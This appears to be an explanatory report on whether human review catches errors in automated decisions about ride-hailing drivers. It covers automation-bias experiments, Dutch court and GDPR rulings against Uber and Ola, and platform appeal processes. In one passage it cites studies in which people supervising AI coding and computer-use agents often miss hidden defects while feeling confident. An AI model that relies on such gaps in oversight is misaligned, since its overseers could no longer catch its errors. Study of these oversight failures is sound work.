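Perfecting any single stage still leaves at least three-quarters of the errors in place, because the other two stages limit how many can be corrected. Moderate improvement at all three corrects far more. A company will correct few of its mistakes if it hires excellent investigators but reviews only the cases of drivers who complain, or if it reviews every case but assigns them to staff who cannot lift a block.

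The fifth row shows why requiring human review of every case may not catch more errors. If the company sends twice as many files to the same number of staff, each file gets half the time. Reviewers may then miss a larger share of the errors, which can cancel the gain from reviewing more files. The company could still truthfully report that its rate of human review had risen from 50% to 100%.

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody outside the platforms has measured all three for deactivations. The factors also affect each other, sometimes helpfully. For example, drivers with strong evidence may be more likely to appeal, which would make errors easier to notice in the appealed cases.

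For pay, the middle factor is barely defined, since most offers have no correct amount to compare them with. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises a related difficulty about hiring under European law. It is hard to establish that the software unduly influenced the person overseeing it when people disagree about what the fair outcome would have been.

### How often people notice the error

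Experiments have concentrated on this middle factor, especially on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the bias persists with new AI tools and seems to vary in size with the task, the interface and who is accountable. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a strict way to measure it: counting the cases where someone first judges correctly and then switches to the machine's wrong answer.

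Some of the largest effects come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced readers did better, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, in which wrong advice also pushed accuracy below the level people reached without AI.

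Like the radiologists, Daniel has more reason to trust the system each time it is right. If 95% of fraud flags are correct, a reviewer who confirms every flag is right 95% of the time. A short run of good advice may not be enough to build this trust. Beck and colleagues varied whether the first three AI suggestions were all right or all wrong, and it made no meaningful difference to how people handled the rest.

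The experiments closest to employment are about hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose three of five candidates to interview, with four minutes for each job, across 1,526 scenarios. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, participants did too, up to 90% of the time. The recommendations sometimes swayed even people who rated them as poor or unimportant.

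In this simulation, the researchers deliberately made the candidates about equally qualified, so a participant with no other reason to prefer one could use the recommendation as a tie-breaker. The 90% therefore shows how easily a biased tool can steer close decisions, but it probably overstates how often people would follow the advice when they had strong evidence against it. Samira's case would be a close decision if Daniel saw only the map, but opening the photograph would make it easy.

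Other research has found much smaller effects. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public on an identification task. In both groups, fewer than one in ten responses showed automation bias, meaning the person abandoned an initial answer to follow incorrect advice. The test did not cover the other form of the bias, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

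The type of participant matters too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine had used crowdworkers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks resembling their real jobs, though the mammogram results show that experts can still show automation bias. Daniel is a paid employee doing his real job, but his quota gives him much the same reason as a crowdworker to finish quickly.

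Only one of these experiments focused on workers' treatment by an algorithmic manager. In *Algorithmic Management with Human Oversight*, Schauer, Schikowski and Schnurr (2025) compared human management, algorithmic management, and algorithmic management with human oversight in a controlled economic experiment. Their preliminary findings were that adding oversight can improve decisions and increase workers' trust. This is the most encouraging result for platforms that promise human review. It shows that the arrangement can work in a laboratory, where reviewers may not face Daniel's queue or his worries about being blamed.

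### Whether explanations and warnings help

A common proposal is to show reviewers why the software reached its result. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations. An explanation of Samira's flag might read "route 30% longer than expected, third occurrence this month". Both details are true, and together they make the accusation more persuasive.

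A better interface does not necessarily make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people checked the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. A new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A platform that judged such a tool by cases closed per hour and staff satisfaction would consider it a success even if decisions were no more accurate.

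Confidence was an equally poor guide in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), where 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced work with hidden defects. Participants often missed the defects while feeling highly confident. Many ran checks that were too generic to expose the problem, and some saw evidence of the defect but misread it. Neither study took place in a human resources department or a platform's support centre, but a reviewer who glances at the map, finds the detour and feels satisfied is making a similar mistake.

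Showing evidence on both sides has worked better. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested people reporting illegal online content with AI help. Compared with conventional explanations, showing evidence for and against each answer reduced the accuracy lost to some AI errors, mostly "near misses." It did not measurably help when the AI's advice was too broad and would have led to disproportionate enforcement. By analogy, showing Daniel both sides might help him see that the detour was innocent, but it might do less to help him see that permanent removal is too harsh for a driver who did once pad a trip.

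Warnings about discrimination had little effect in the Joint Research Centre experiment. Gaudeul and colleagues had 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. Others had advice from a "generic" AI that used both, and the researchers told them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The display also showed how each characteristic had affected the applicant's grade. Participants were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. They tended to favour women when they had no AI advice but discriminated against them when advised by the generic AI. The Commission's summary (EU Policy Lab, 2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

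Changing the reviewer's task or state of mind may do more than adding information. In the hiring simulation by Wilson and colleagues, people who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype. Beck and colleagues found that people sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct suggestions. A bonus of 75p for the most accurate tenth of participants had no effect, but this may be because the bonus was so small.

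Effort had a clearer influence. In the same experiment, participants who had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong made fewer corrections and missed more errors. Their overall accuracy did not fall, because they also made fewer mistaken corrections. Many review systems could easily make overruling the algorithm more work than confirming it. If Daniel can uphold Samira's block with one click but must write a paragraph to reverse it, the extra work discourages him from reversing it.

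### Green's critique and the question of blame

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and found two faults. The policies assume that people can perform the oversight they describe, but the evidence suggests that people mostly cannot, and that neither explanations nor training reliably fixes this. The policies also lend legitimacy to flawed systems, because officials and vendors can point to the human check instead of showing that the algorithm is fit to use.

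Green writes about governments, but his reasoning also applies to a platform that answers every complaint about its fraud software by mentioning its reviewers. In a later comment on automated platform decisions, quoted by Hindi (2025) in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, he said that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

The case for keeping even a weak check is strong where the company would use the software anyway. In the model above, review restores 100 accounts out of 1,000, and those 100 drivers would not want it abolished. The case is weaker where human review is what made the software acceptable, which is why Green's second point matters here. Suppose a company would not dare adopt a stricter fraud rule without promising human review, and the stricter rule wrongly blocks 1,500 drivers instead of 1,000. If review corrects 10%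 of the errors, 1,350 innocent drivers are still blocked, which is worse than the old rule with no review at all. It is hard to measure how often the promise of review has this effect, because that requires knowing what a company would otherwise have done.

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the person nearest the failure can absorb the blame, even though they may have had little control over what the system did. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

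In her account of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the operators were in a position much like Daniel's. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, so they inferred it from another tank. That tank stayed full, which misled them into shutting off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor. Early newspaper coverage blamed human error. Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that the coverage left out the people who designed the control room and the managers who had tolerated a recurring fault. She sees the same pattern in the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 and in the response to a self-driving Uber car killing a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, when attention turned to the safety driver.

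If a newspaper took up Samira's case, the platform could restore her account, apologise for an agent's mistake and retrain Daniel, but the rule that treats detours around roadworks as fraud would keep flagging other drivers. Daniel's situation differs from that of Elish's operators, whose mistakes were public and catastrophic. Most wrong deactivations never make the news, so he is more likely to be blamed for reinstating a fraudster than for keeping out an honest driver. Expecting blame would therefore push him towards confirming the algorithm's decisions, although the concept of the crumple zone might suggest that it would make him more careful.

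### When people override too often

Overruling the software often does not make someone a good reviewer. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people tried to tell truthful statements from lies with the help of an algorithm that was right 90% of the time. Those who saw its predictions were right only 76% of the time, because they sometimes rejected good advice. With a weak algorithm, they were right 57% of the time, which was not significantly better than the algorithm alone. This was a laboratory task, but the reluctance to endorse an accusation is relevant to fraud flags, where it would help Samira but also a driver who really was padding trips.

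The professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment also rejected AI recommendations that predicted applicants' performance fairly well, although most would have earned more by always following them. When the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they earned no more than colleagues without AI. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, and found that participants overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own hiring preferences. Green similarly cites judges who overrode risk-assessment tools in harmful ways, for example by detaining defendants who would have been released if the judges had followed the tool.

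The correction model counts only the errors that review fixes and leaves out those it introduces. Suppose that of 1,000 fraud flags, 100 are wrong and 900 are right. With the same starting probabilities, review corrects 10 of the wrong flags. If reviewers also doubt 5% of the correct flags they see and act on half of those doubts, they let about 11 dishonest drivers back in, and the number of wrong outcomes rises from 100 to 101.

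Now suppose training makes the reviewers more suspicious of the software. They notice 60% of the wrong flags but also doubt 15% of the right ones. They correct 15 errors and create about 34, for a total of 119. The override rate more than doubles, and the decisions become less accurate.

Whether they have become worse depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Five more honest drivers keep their livelihoods, but some 20 more dishonest ones go on adding a few pounds to their fares. Many people would accept that trade for padded trips, but they would be much less likely to accept it if the drivers were flagged for assaulting passengers.

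Overriding the software improves decisions when the reviewer has information that the software lacks. Earlier research cited in the lie-detection study similarly found that combining people with AI tends to help on tasks where people already outperform the AI, and to hurt where the AI is better alone. Daniel is probably no better than the software at judging intention from a location trace, but he is much better at it when he also has a photograph of a burst water main.

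The best workplace evidence for human involvement fits this pattern. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 recruitment jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. They compared the gender balance of candidate lists produced by AI recommendations alone, by recruiters searching alone, and by recruiters who looked at the recommendations before searching themselves. Recruiters alone produced fairer lists than the AI alone, and the combination produced the fairest.

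Those recruiters worked under very different conditions from Daniel's. They could search more than 180,000 CVs themselves, looked at an average of 106 for each job, were responsible for the final list, and could ignore the recommendations entirely. They also chose which jobs to use the AI for, often according to how difficult the job seemed, which complicates the result because the jobs in each group may have differed from the start. The study also measured gender fairness in who was viewed and contacted, and Jobindex does not know who was eventually hired.

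## When courts and regulators treat human review as nominal

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts serious decisions that software makes alone. The restriction does not apply when a person is meaningfully involved, so companies have a strong reason to say that one was. Courts and regulators therefore have to find out what the reviewers did. Dutch courts and regulators have tried several times, because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, and two courts reached opposite conclusions about the same team of reviewers.

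### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article is worded as a right, but *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes it as a ban in principle. The ban applies only if software alone made the decision and the decision has effects that significant. Permanent removal from a platform easily meets the second condition, since it ends both a contract and a source of income.

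Despite the ban, a company may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. In an example from Gellert and colleagues, a bank whose computer decides on a mortgage must let the customer ask an employee to reconsider. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

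A worker's rights under Article 22 therefore depend heavily on the word "solely". Suppose Samira drove in an EU city instead of Leeds, where British law now differs. If software alone blocked her account and no exception applied, the block would be unlawful. If the contract exception applied, the platform would owe her a human reconsideration and an explanation. If an employee took a meaningful part in the block, Article 22 would not apply, but she could still use other parts of the GDPR, such as the right to a copy of her data.

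Regulators anticipated that companies would add a human reviewer for show. Guidelines from 2018, written by the group of national authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board, treat a decision as solely automated if employees rubber-stamp it. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the Dutch cases, Metikoš (2023) explains that under this guidance the involvement must be more than symbolic and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The law firm BDK Advokati adds in *Uber judgment* that this person must consider all the relevant data. Daniel, who had a map and a fraud score on his screen, would fail that requirement if he never opened the photograph, even if he had the authority to lift the block.

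The guidance deals with reviewers who contribute nothing but is less helpful about those who contribute a little. Gellert and colleagues considered it debatable how far Article 22 covers largely automated decisions. They thought it arguably did not apply when a bank employee refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation.

### One review team, two verdicts

In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ruled on three cases that drivers had brought with the support of the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU). Two were against Uber and one was against Ola, another ride-hailing company. One of the Uber cases concerned four drivers the company had removed for alleged fraud.

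Uber told the court that its software only flagged cases. A specialised team then investigated the facts, using internal protocols and its own knowledge and experience, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making*. Two team members had to agree before Uber closed an account. The court accepted this and found that the decisions were not solely automated, so the drivers had no right to an explanation of the algorithm.

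This was partly because Dutch civil courts treat a statement as proven if the other side does not contest it, and the drivers had not contested Uber's description of its team. The following month, Gellert and two colleagues, all specialists in the field, still called the result clear-cut because a whole team had taken the decisions.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. Uber described its process much as it had before. It said that software with dozens of rules looked for fraud, and that two members of the risk team then made the final decision under protocols that required them to look beyond the software's information. This time the drivers argued that no meaningful human intervention had taken place, and the court looked for evidence of what the team had done in their cases. It held that Uber had not shown that the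 review was "much more than a purely symbolic act".

These are the facts that decided the point:

- The reviewers worked remotely from an Uber office in Kraków, and Uber did not make clear what qualifications or knowledge they had, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*.
- The court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted the three drivers or otherwise let them give their side, as BDK Advokati report.
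- Uber did not explain how its reviewers had influenced the decisions.
- The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and decided on the basis of that conversation. This detail comes from WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the deactivation ruling.
- Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account, and nobody disputed this. The court found it plausible that a person had really intervened in that case, and the fourth driver lost.

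TaxiPoint's article, which follows the claimants' press release, counts all four drivers as "robo-fired". The most useful part of the judgment is the distinction between the fourth driver and the other three, because all four cases involved the same company, software and team, and the interview set the fourth apart.

Uber's argument failed despite its rule that two reviewers must agree, and rightly so, because the value of a second reviewer depends on whether the two judge independently. Suppose each reviewer notices 40% of wrong flags, and one objection is enough to keep the account open. If they judge independently, together they catch 64%, because both miss the error 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. If they look at the same screen and make the same mistakes, they still catch only about 40%. Uber gave the court no way to tell which situation applied to its drivers.

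The judgment establishes only what Uber failed to prove, so the team in Kraków may have investigated some cases carefully and documented them badly. But only Uber had the records, and a driver who has received a short message cannot show what an employee in another country read. If courts accepted the company's description without evidence, as the first court did, a driver could almost never win.

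Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "robust processes", including meaningful human review. It also said the rulings related only to a few drivers deactivated between 2018 and 2020 in very specific circumstances.

### Penalties for an explanation that never came

Because the court considered the three removals solely automated, the drivers were entitled to know how the software had reached its result. Uber had to disclose the factors behind the decisions and their weights at an aggregate level, in enough detail for the drivers to understand the reasons for their removal. Uber objected that this would expose trade secrets and help fraudsters evade detection. Metikoš explains that the court found withholding everything neither proportionate nor necessary, since a partial explanation could protect the company's secrets. Fountain Court, the barristers' chambers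 of a lawyer who advised the drivers' side, stresses that the court weighed secrecy against the harm of unexplained dismissals.

Six months later two of the drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal, returned to the District Court because Uber still had not complied. On 5 October 2023 the court held that Uber owed them €584,000 in penalties, or €4,000 a day for 146 days, and refused to cap the total. The fullest account, ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, comes from the claimants' side. It quotes the judge's suggestion that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid revealing its business and revenue model.

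The two drivers had asked how the software judged them. According to ADCU, Uber sent them more information about its human review but none about the profiling or the algorithm's logic, and again argued that the decisions had not been automated. Even an accurate description of the reviewers can leave a driver unable to answer the accusation, because it does not reveal which trips looked suspicious or why.

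The penalties show that a court can make secrecy expensive, but the process is slow. Uber had removed these drivers in 2020 or earlier, and in October 2023 they were still waiting to learn why.

### What the Dutch courts held about pay

Pay disputes under Article 22, by contrast, are about whether the automated decision significantly affects the driver. There is little argument over whether the decision was made "solely" by automated means, because nobody claims that a person checks each fare or chooses which driver receives a job.

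In 2021 the drivers mostly lost on this point. The District Court held that they had not shown that Uber's system for matching drivers with passengers had a legal or significant effect. It held the same about Ola's earning profiles, irregularity detection and trip assignment, although it accepted that these systems influenced drivers' behaviour.

Ola's automatic deductions were the exception. When the software classified a trip as invalid, it took money from the driver's earnings. The court considered this significant because it affected drivers' rights under their contract with Ola. It ordered Ola to disclose the main criteria and their role in the decision, so drivers could check whether a deduction was correct. Gellert and colleagues believed this was the first time a court in Europe had recognised a right to such an explanation.

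Such a deduction, like a deactivation for fraud, depends on a factual claim, and a reviewer with the trip record could often determine whether the trip was invalid.

The Court of Appeal went further in 2023 and included ordinary fares. In its view, Uber's dynamic pricing, "taken as a whole", affects drivers to a considerable extent because the system applies to every passenger and makes "successive decisions, each with financial consequences". This reasoning allows a driver to rely on the total loss, even though each individual loss is tiny.

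The court ordered Uber to explain how it uses drivers' data and profiling to set upfront prices and distribute work. Ola had to provide similar information about its earning profiles and the "fraud probability scores" it used to allocate work and fares. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, counted five processes at the two companies that the court had brought under Article 22: assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, scoring the probability of fraud, and deactivating accounts on suspicion of fraud.

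However, these were requests for information. The court did not decide whether any fare was too low, and its order did not give drivers access to anyone who could raise a fare.

The claimants in the collective action that began in September 2026 seek much more. They argue that Uber's automated fares and job allocation violate the Article 22 ban itself and that no exception applies, according to WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the summons. They want the court to stop the practice, make Uber destroy the personal data it used in its pricing models, and award damages. The claim covers anyone who has driven at least one Uber trip since 1 December 2020 in the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, France, Poland, Romania or the UK.

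The claimants' estimates of average lost income in the extract cover only the drivers who lost money, who made up 66.7% of the British drivers in the data and 48% of the Dutch ones. By the claimants' own figures, slightly more than half of the Dutch sample had no fall in hourly earnings.

The contract exception may become the main obstacle for the claimants. Uber could argue that only software can price huge numbers of trips within seconds. The claimants could answer that the company operated for years with a fixed formula that needed no profile of the driver. A European Commission proposal from November 2025 would help Uber by rewording Article 22 so that an automated decision can count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

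If a court accepted the exception, Uber would have to let drivers contest fares with a human reviewer. Khurram could then challenge his £90 for 240 miles, but the reviewer would still have no standard for judging it.

### The 2026 fine and Uber's reply

The Dutch data protection authority's case against Uber began with a 2020 complaint to the French regulator, CNIL. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, filed it on behalf of drivers, who eventually numbered 171. The Dutch authority then took over the investigation. CNIL lists two earlier fines in the same proceedings, one of €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and one of €290 million in July 2024 for transferring data outside the EU.

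The third decision, dated 17 August 2026 and announced on 21 August, imposed the €824,990,000 fine for automatically blocking drivers between 2018 and 2022. It is the second-largest GDPR fine so far, after Meta's €1.2 billion in 2023. The authority treated both the blocks for suspected fraud and those for low ratings as solely automated decisions, and found that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said drivers had lost their income "from one moment to the next".

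Uber maintains that its policies include human review, that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent removals. Sterling reports that Uber also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, citing 126 drivers deactivated in Europe for low ratings in 2021. ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026) quotes an Uber statement that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago".

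The figure of 126 covers only one reason for deactivation in one year, while the case spans five years and includes suspensions for suspected fraud, which may have been far more common. A small number could justify a smaller fine, but it does not show whether a person took part in those 126 decisions.

The argument about brief suspensions concerns whether the decisions were significant. The authority and CNIL considered even a temporary block serious because the driver cannot earn through the app while it lasts. The argument would be reasonable for a ten-minute block, but a driver who pays weekly rent on a car would probably consider losing two or three days serious.

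Uber's claim that the practices are over is better supported, since the European Data Protection Board also records that it has stopped the violations. The latest entry, from 8 October 2026, lists Uber's appeal as pending. The fine could still be reduced or overturned, as large GDPR fines often are after years of appeals. The drivers do not receive the fine in any case, but PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a separate class action for compensation.

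### No reviewer at all, or one who changes nothing

The 2026 decision and the 2023 judgment describe different failures. In 2023 everyone agreed that Uber had a risk team, and the court had to decide whether the team's review was more than symbolic. In 2026 the authority found that no person was involved when the software blocked the accounts. An investigator can establish this from the system's design and logs. Judging whether a review was symbolic requires more evidence, such as what the reviewers read, whom they spoke to and how often they disagreed with the flag.

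Both failures can occur in a single fraud case. The software suspends the driver immediately, and the risk team later decides whether to make the removal permanent. This may explain part of the dispute between Uber and the authority. Uber's statement that it did not permanently remove drivers for fraud without human review refers to the later decision. The authority's finding on fraud concerns the initial automatic suspension, so both can be true. But the authority also says that software permanently removed some drivers for low ratings, which Uber denies.

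A company with no human review can add it at little cost by having an employee check each flag before the block takes effect. At one minute per flag, 1,000 flags a week would take about 17 hours, less than half of one person's working week. The authority's objection that nobody was involved would no longer apply, but the company would then have the problem that the appeal court identified in 2023.

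### When the reviewer simply follows a score

The Court of Justice of the EU, whose interpretation of the GDPR binds national courts, has made this kind of arrangement riskier. Its judgment in SCHUFA (case C-634/21, December 2023) concerned a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it gave only general information and argued that only the bank had made a decision.

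The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court was concerned about a gap in protection, because the applicant could not have obtained an explanation from either the bank or the agency if the agency's argument had been accepted. The bank made the formal decision but did not know how the score worked, and the agency, which did know, claimed to have decided nothing.

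The closest parallel to SCHUFA is a platform that buys fraud scores or identity checks from another company and removes drivers who fail them. Uber uses its own fraud software, so the case does not fit exactly, but its reasoning is still relevant. The Court gave more weight to what determined the result than to who formally made the decision. Under that reasoning, an employee's right to disagree with the score would matter little if the employee almost never did so.

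The Court did not define how much reliance counts as drawing "strongly" on a score, and agreement rates alone cannot show whether reviewers are doing so. If reviewers confirm 97% of the fraud flags with scores above 90, they may be following the score, or they may be investigating carefully and reaching the same conclusion because the score is accurate. A company could find out by giving reviewers some files with the score hidden or altered. If their decisions change with the score while the evidence stays the same, they are drawing strongly on it.

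A second judgment, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22, February 2025), deals with the explanation people should receive. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a clear and concise account of the procedure and principles actually used. Telling the person how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complicated formula would not.

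From such an explanation, a driver like Samira could learn that the third long detour triggered the flag and that two would not have, so she would know to send evidence about the third. If the explanation were about a fare, she could learn whether her record of accepting cheap trips had lowered the offer, which drivers suspect but cannot check.

The Court also limited the use of trade secrets to withhold information. A company that considers the information protected must give it to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests case by case. National law cannot rule out disclosure in every case that involves a trade secret. Two years earlier, the Amsterdam appeal court had used similar reasoning to reject a blanket refusal to disclose.

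### How a company can escape the ban

A removal falls outside the ban only if a reviewer with the authority and competence to reverse it considers relevant evidence beyond the software's output and does not simply follow a score. Under the 2023 judgment, the company must also be able to prove this for the individual case. Hearing the worker before deciding is strong evidence of real human involvement, though no court in these cases made it a formal requirement.

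This test is stricter than asking whether a human was involved, and it would catch many hurried reviews. Its weakness is that it works as a threshold. A company whose review falls short faces the ban, the duty to offer human intervention and the duty to explain, but Article 22 imposes none of these on a company whose review barely passes.

For example, company A lets software remove drivers under the contract exception. It explains each decision and has a well-staffed team to reconsider it, which restores 60 of every 100 drivers removed by mistake. At company B, an employee phones each driver before removal, listens for five minutes and occasionally cancels the flag, which saves 10 of every 100 drivers flagged by mistake. B has a good argument that its decisions are not solely automated. If a court agrees, B has fewer duties than A under Article 22, even though a wrongly accused driver would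 be much better off at A.

It is hard to regulate automated decisions without some threshold for human involvement. Software informs many workplace decisions, including those where a manager reads a spreadsheet and then dismisses someone. A rule that treated this the same as a system closing accounts overnight would impose its heaviest duties on decisions that people really do make. The threshold also gives companies a reason to involve staff. Even a five-minute call is useful, because a driver can use it to explain circumstances such as a burst water main.

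There is a better case for applying the right to an explanation to decisions that are not solely automated. The Amsterdam appeal court limited the right to solely automated decisions, relying on the English and French versions of the GDPR. Metikoš finds this unconvincing because those versions also allow a wider reading, and notes that in 2020 the Austrian data protection authority granted a request for an explanation of a decision that was not solely automated. Workers may need to understand an algorithm that only assisted a human, particularly if the human mostly agreed with it.

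The appeal court asked whether a person had really intervened, which it could judge from contacts, qualifications and records. None of these rulings depended on how many wrong decisions the reviewers corrected, and an individual lawsuit rarely provides the data to calculate an error rate. The Platform Work Directive avoids part of the problem by requiring a human decision on every suspension or removal, but important GDPR rights still apply only if the reviewer did too little. The fourth driver in the 2023 case lost the account despite getting an interview, and because of that interview could not make Uber explain what its software had found.

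## What happens to an internal appeal and how often it succeeds

Few deactivated drivers get their case before a court. Most can only file an internal appeal, which asks the company that closed the account to reconsider. Platforms describe this process in some detail but publish little about its results. The available figures come mainly from drivers' groups, and the success rates range from 2% to 90%. All of these figures concern deactivation, because hardly anyone has counted the outcomes of pay disputes.

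### Notice, reasons and eligibility

According to Uber's *Putting Fairness in the Driver's Seat* (2026), drivers get a warning "whenever possible" if a report could lead to them losing access to the app. If Uber then closes the account, a message in the app gives the reason and includes a button to request a review. Uber announced similar warnings for New York drivers in mid-2025. Wishnia's *NYC App-Based Drivers* describes a banner that stays on the home screen for seven days. A driver who taps it might learn that a rider reported inappropriate personal questions on 25 April, and can then fill in a form to give their own account.

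A driver who carried 20 passengers that day still has to guess which of them complained. Uber deliberately gives few details so that drivers can't identify the rider, and it has a good reason, since a driver may know where that rider lives. But an innocent driver needs those details, for example to find the relevant dashcam footage.

Colorado regulates these steps by law. Under the statute, which FindLaw reproduces, a platform has 24 hours to send a deactivated driver a written explanation detailed enough for the driver to understand the reasons. However, the platform's procedures need not provide a reason when the allegation is assault or other egregious misconduct, so drivers accused of such misconduct may learn less than others about why they were deactivated.

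Some lockouts carry no right of appeal. Uber's *Understanding why drivers and delivery people can lose access to their accounts*, its current American policy, classes a failed background check as a loss of eligibility rather than a deactivation. The driver is out of work either way, but generally cannot appeal a loss of eligibility unless local law requires otherwise. Drivers Union's *2021 Annual Narrative Report* lists background checks as the most common cause of unwarranted deactivation among the Seattle organisation's early cases. It gives the example of an accident that appeared on a driver's record even though the driver was not at fault.

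Colorado gives drivers a right to reconsideration only when a lockout lasts at least 72 hours, so a driver locked out for a day and a half over a false report of drunkenness gets an explanation but no appeal. In New York, Uber developed a review panel with the Independent Drivers Guild, a drivers' organisation that Uber partly funds. *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft’s ‘Unfair’ Driver Deactivation Practices* (Khafagy, 2025) reports that the panel is open only to drivers who have not been accused of crimes such as theft or assault while on the app.

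### Who reviews the appeal, and by what standard

If Samira had driven in Denver, she would have had 30 days to appeal. Uber's *Colorado Deactivation and Suspension Policy* (2026) lets drivers add a written explanation and files such as dashcam videos, audio recordings and police reports, and commits Uber to considering them, which would have included her photograph of the closed road. Colorado's rules on notice and reconsideration would not have entitled her to see the trip data or the fraud score behind the block.

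Uber promises that "a real person" evaluates every appeal. Lyft told Khafagy that another member of its safety team reviews the evidence and decides. These descriptions leave out how long the reviewer spends on a case and whether the reviewer sees the first decision before forming a view. In Italy, Uber promises that there will "always be a manual human review", but in the United States it promises only that manual reviews will "always play a role".

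Deactivated drivers in California told CalMatters (2026) that they first reach what seem to be bots, then agents who follow a script and rarely have the power to help. Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) similarly describes call-centre workers with little authority to overturn a decision.

Karim Sawadogo's case suggests that the outcome of an appeal depends heavily on which employee reviews it. Wilkins reports in *Uber Drivers Say They're Getting Locked Out of the App* that a passenger accused Sawadogo, a Denver driver with more than 20,000 Uber trips, of drinking and driving. He does not drink, for religious reasons. He flagged down a police officer, who sent him to a drug and alcohol clinic, and he forwarded the clinic's paperwork to Uber. He stayed locked out for almost nine months. He then flew to San Francisco and went to Uber's headquarters, where one employee turned him away.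 When he came back, another restored his account in about ten minutes.

By his account, Sawadogo already had the evidence, so he needed someone who would read it and could act on it. Uber has since made one part of such a case easier by offering to pay for a drug test when a driver wants to challenge a false claim of impairment.

The standard of review matters as much as the reviewer. In its 2023 slides for Minnesota officials, Uber listed three grounds for overturning a deactivation:

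- The driver supplies "new and relevant" information that proves innocence, such as dashcam footage or a police report.
- Uber made an error in the deactivation, or when the driver first signed up.
- The passenger made the report in the hope of a refund.

A truthful driver with no recording may satisfy none of them. Devins Baker, who has driven in the San Francisco Bay Area for eight years, told CalMatters that he once braked hard to avoid a person who had run onto the freeway. His passenger, who was not wearing a seat belt, fell out of his seat. Baker thinks he lost his Uber account because of this but can't be sure, because he never found out who complained. If he is right, he has a good explanation, but his word alone would not prove it.

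The requirement that information be new could also disadvantage drivers who respond promptly. Uber now invites drivers to respond to reports before it decides, so a driver who does may have nothing left to add on appeal. If Samira had sent her photograph at that stage and the first reviewer had ignored it, she would have to argue that Uber made an error without knowing what the reviewer had looked at. Uber may have relaxed the test since 2023, but its 2026 account of the appeal process gives no standard.

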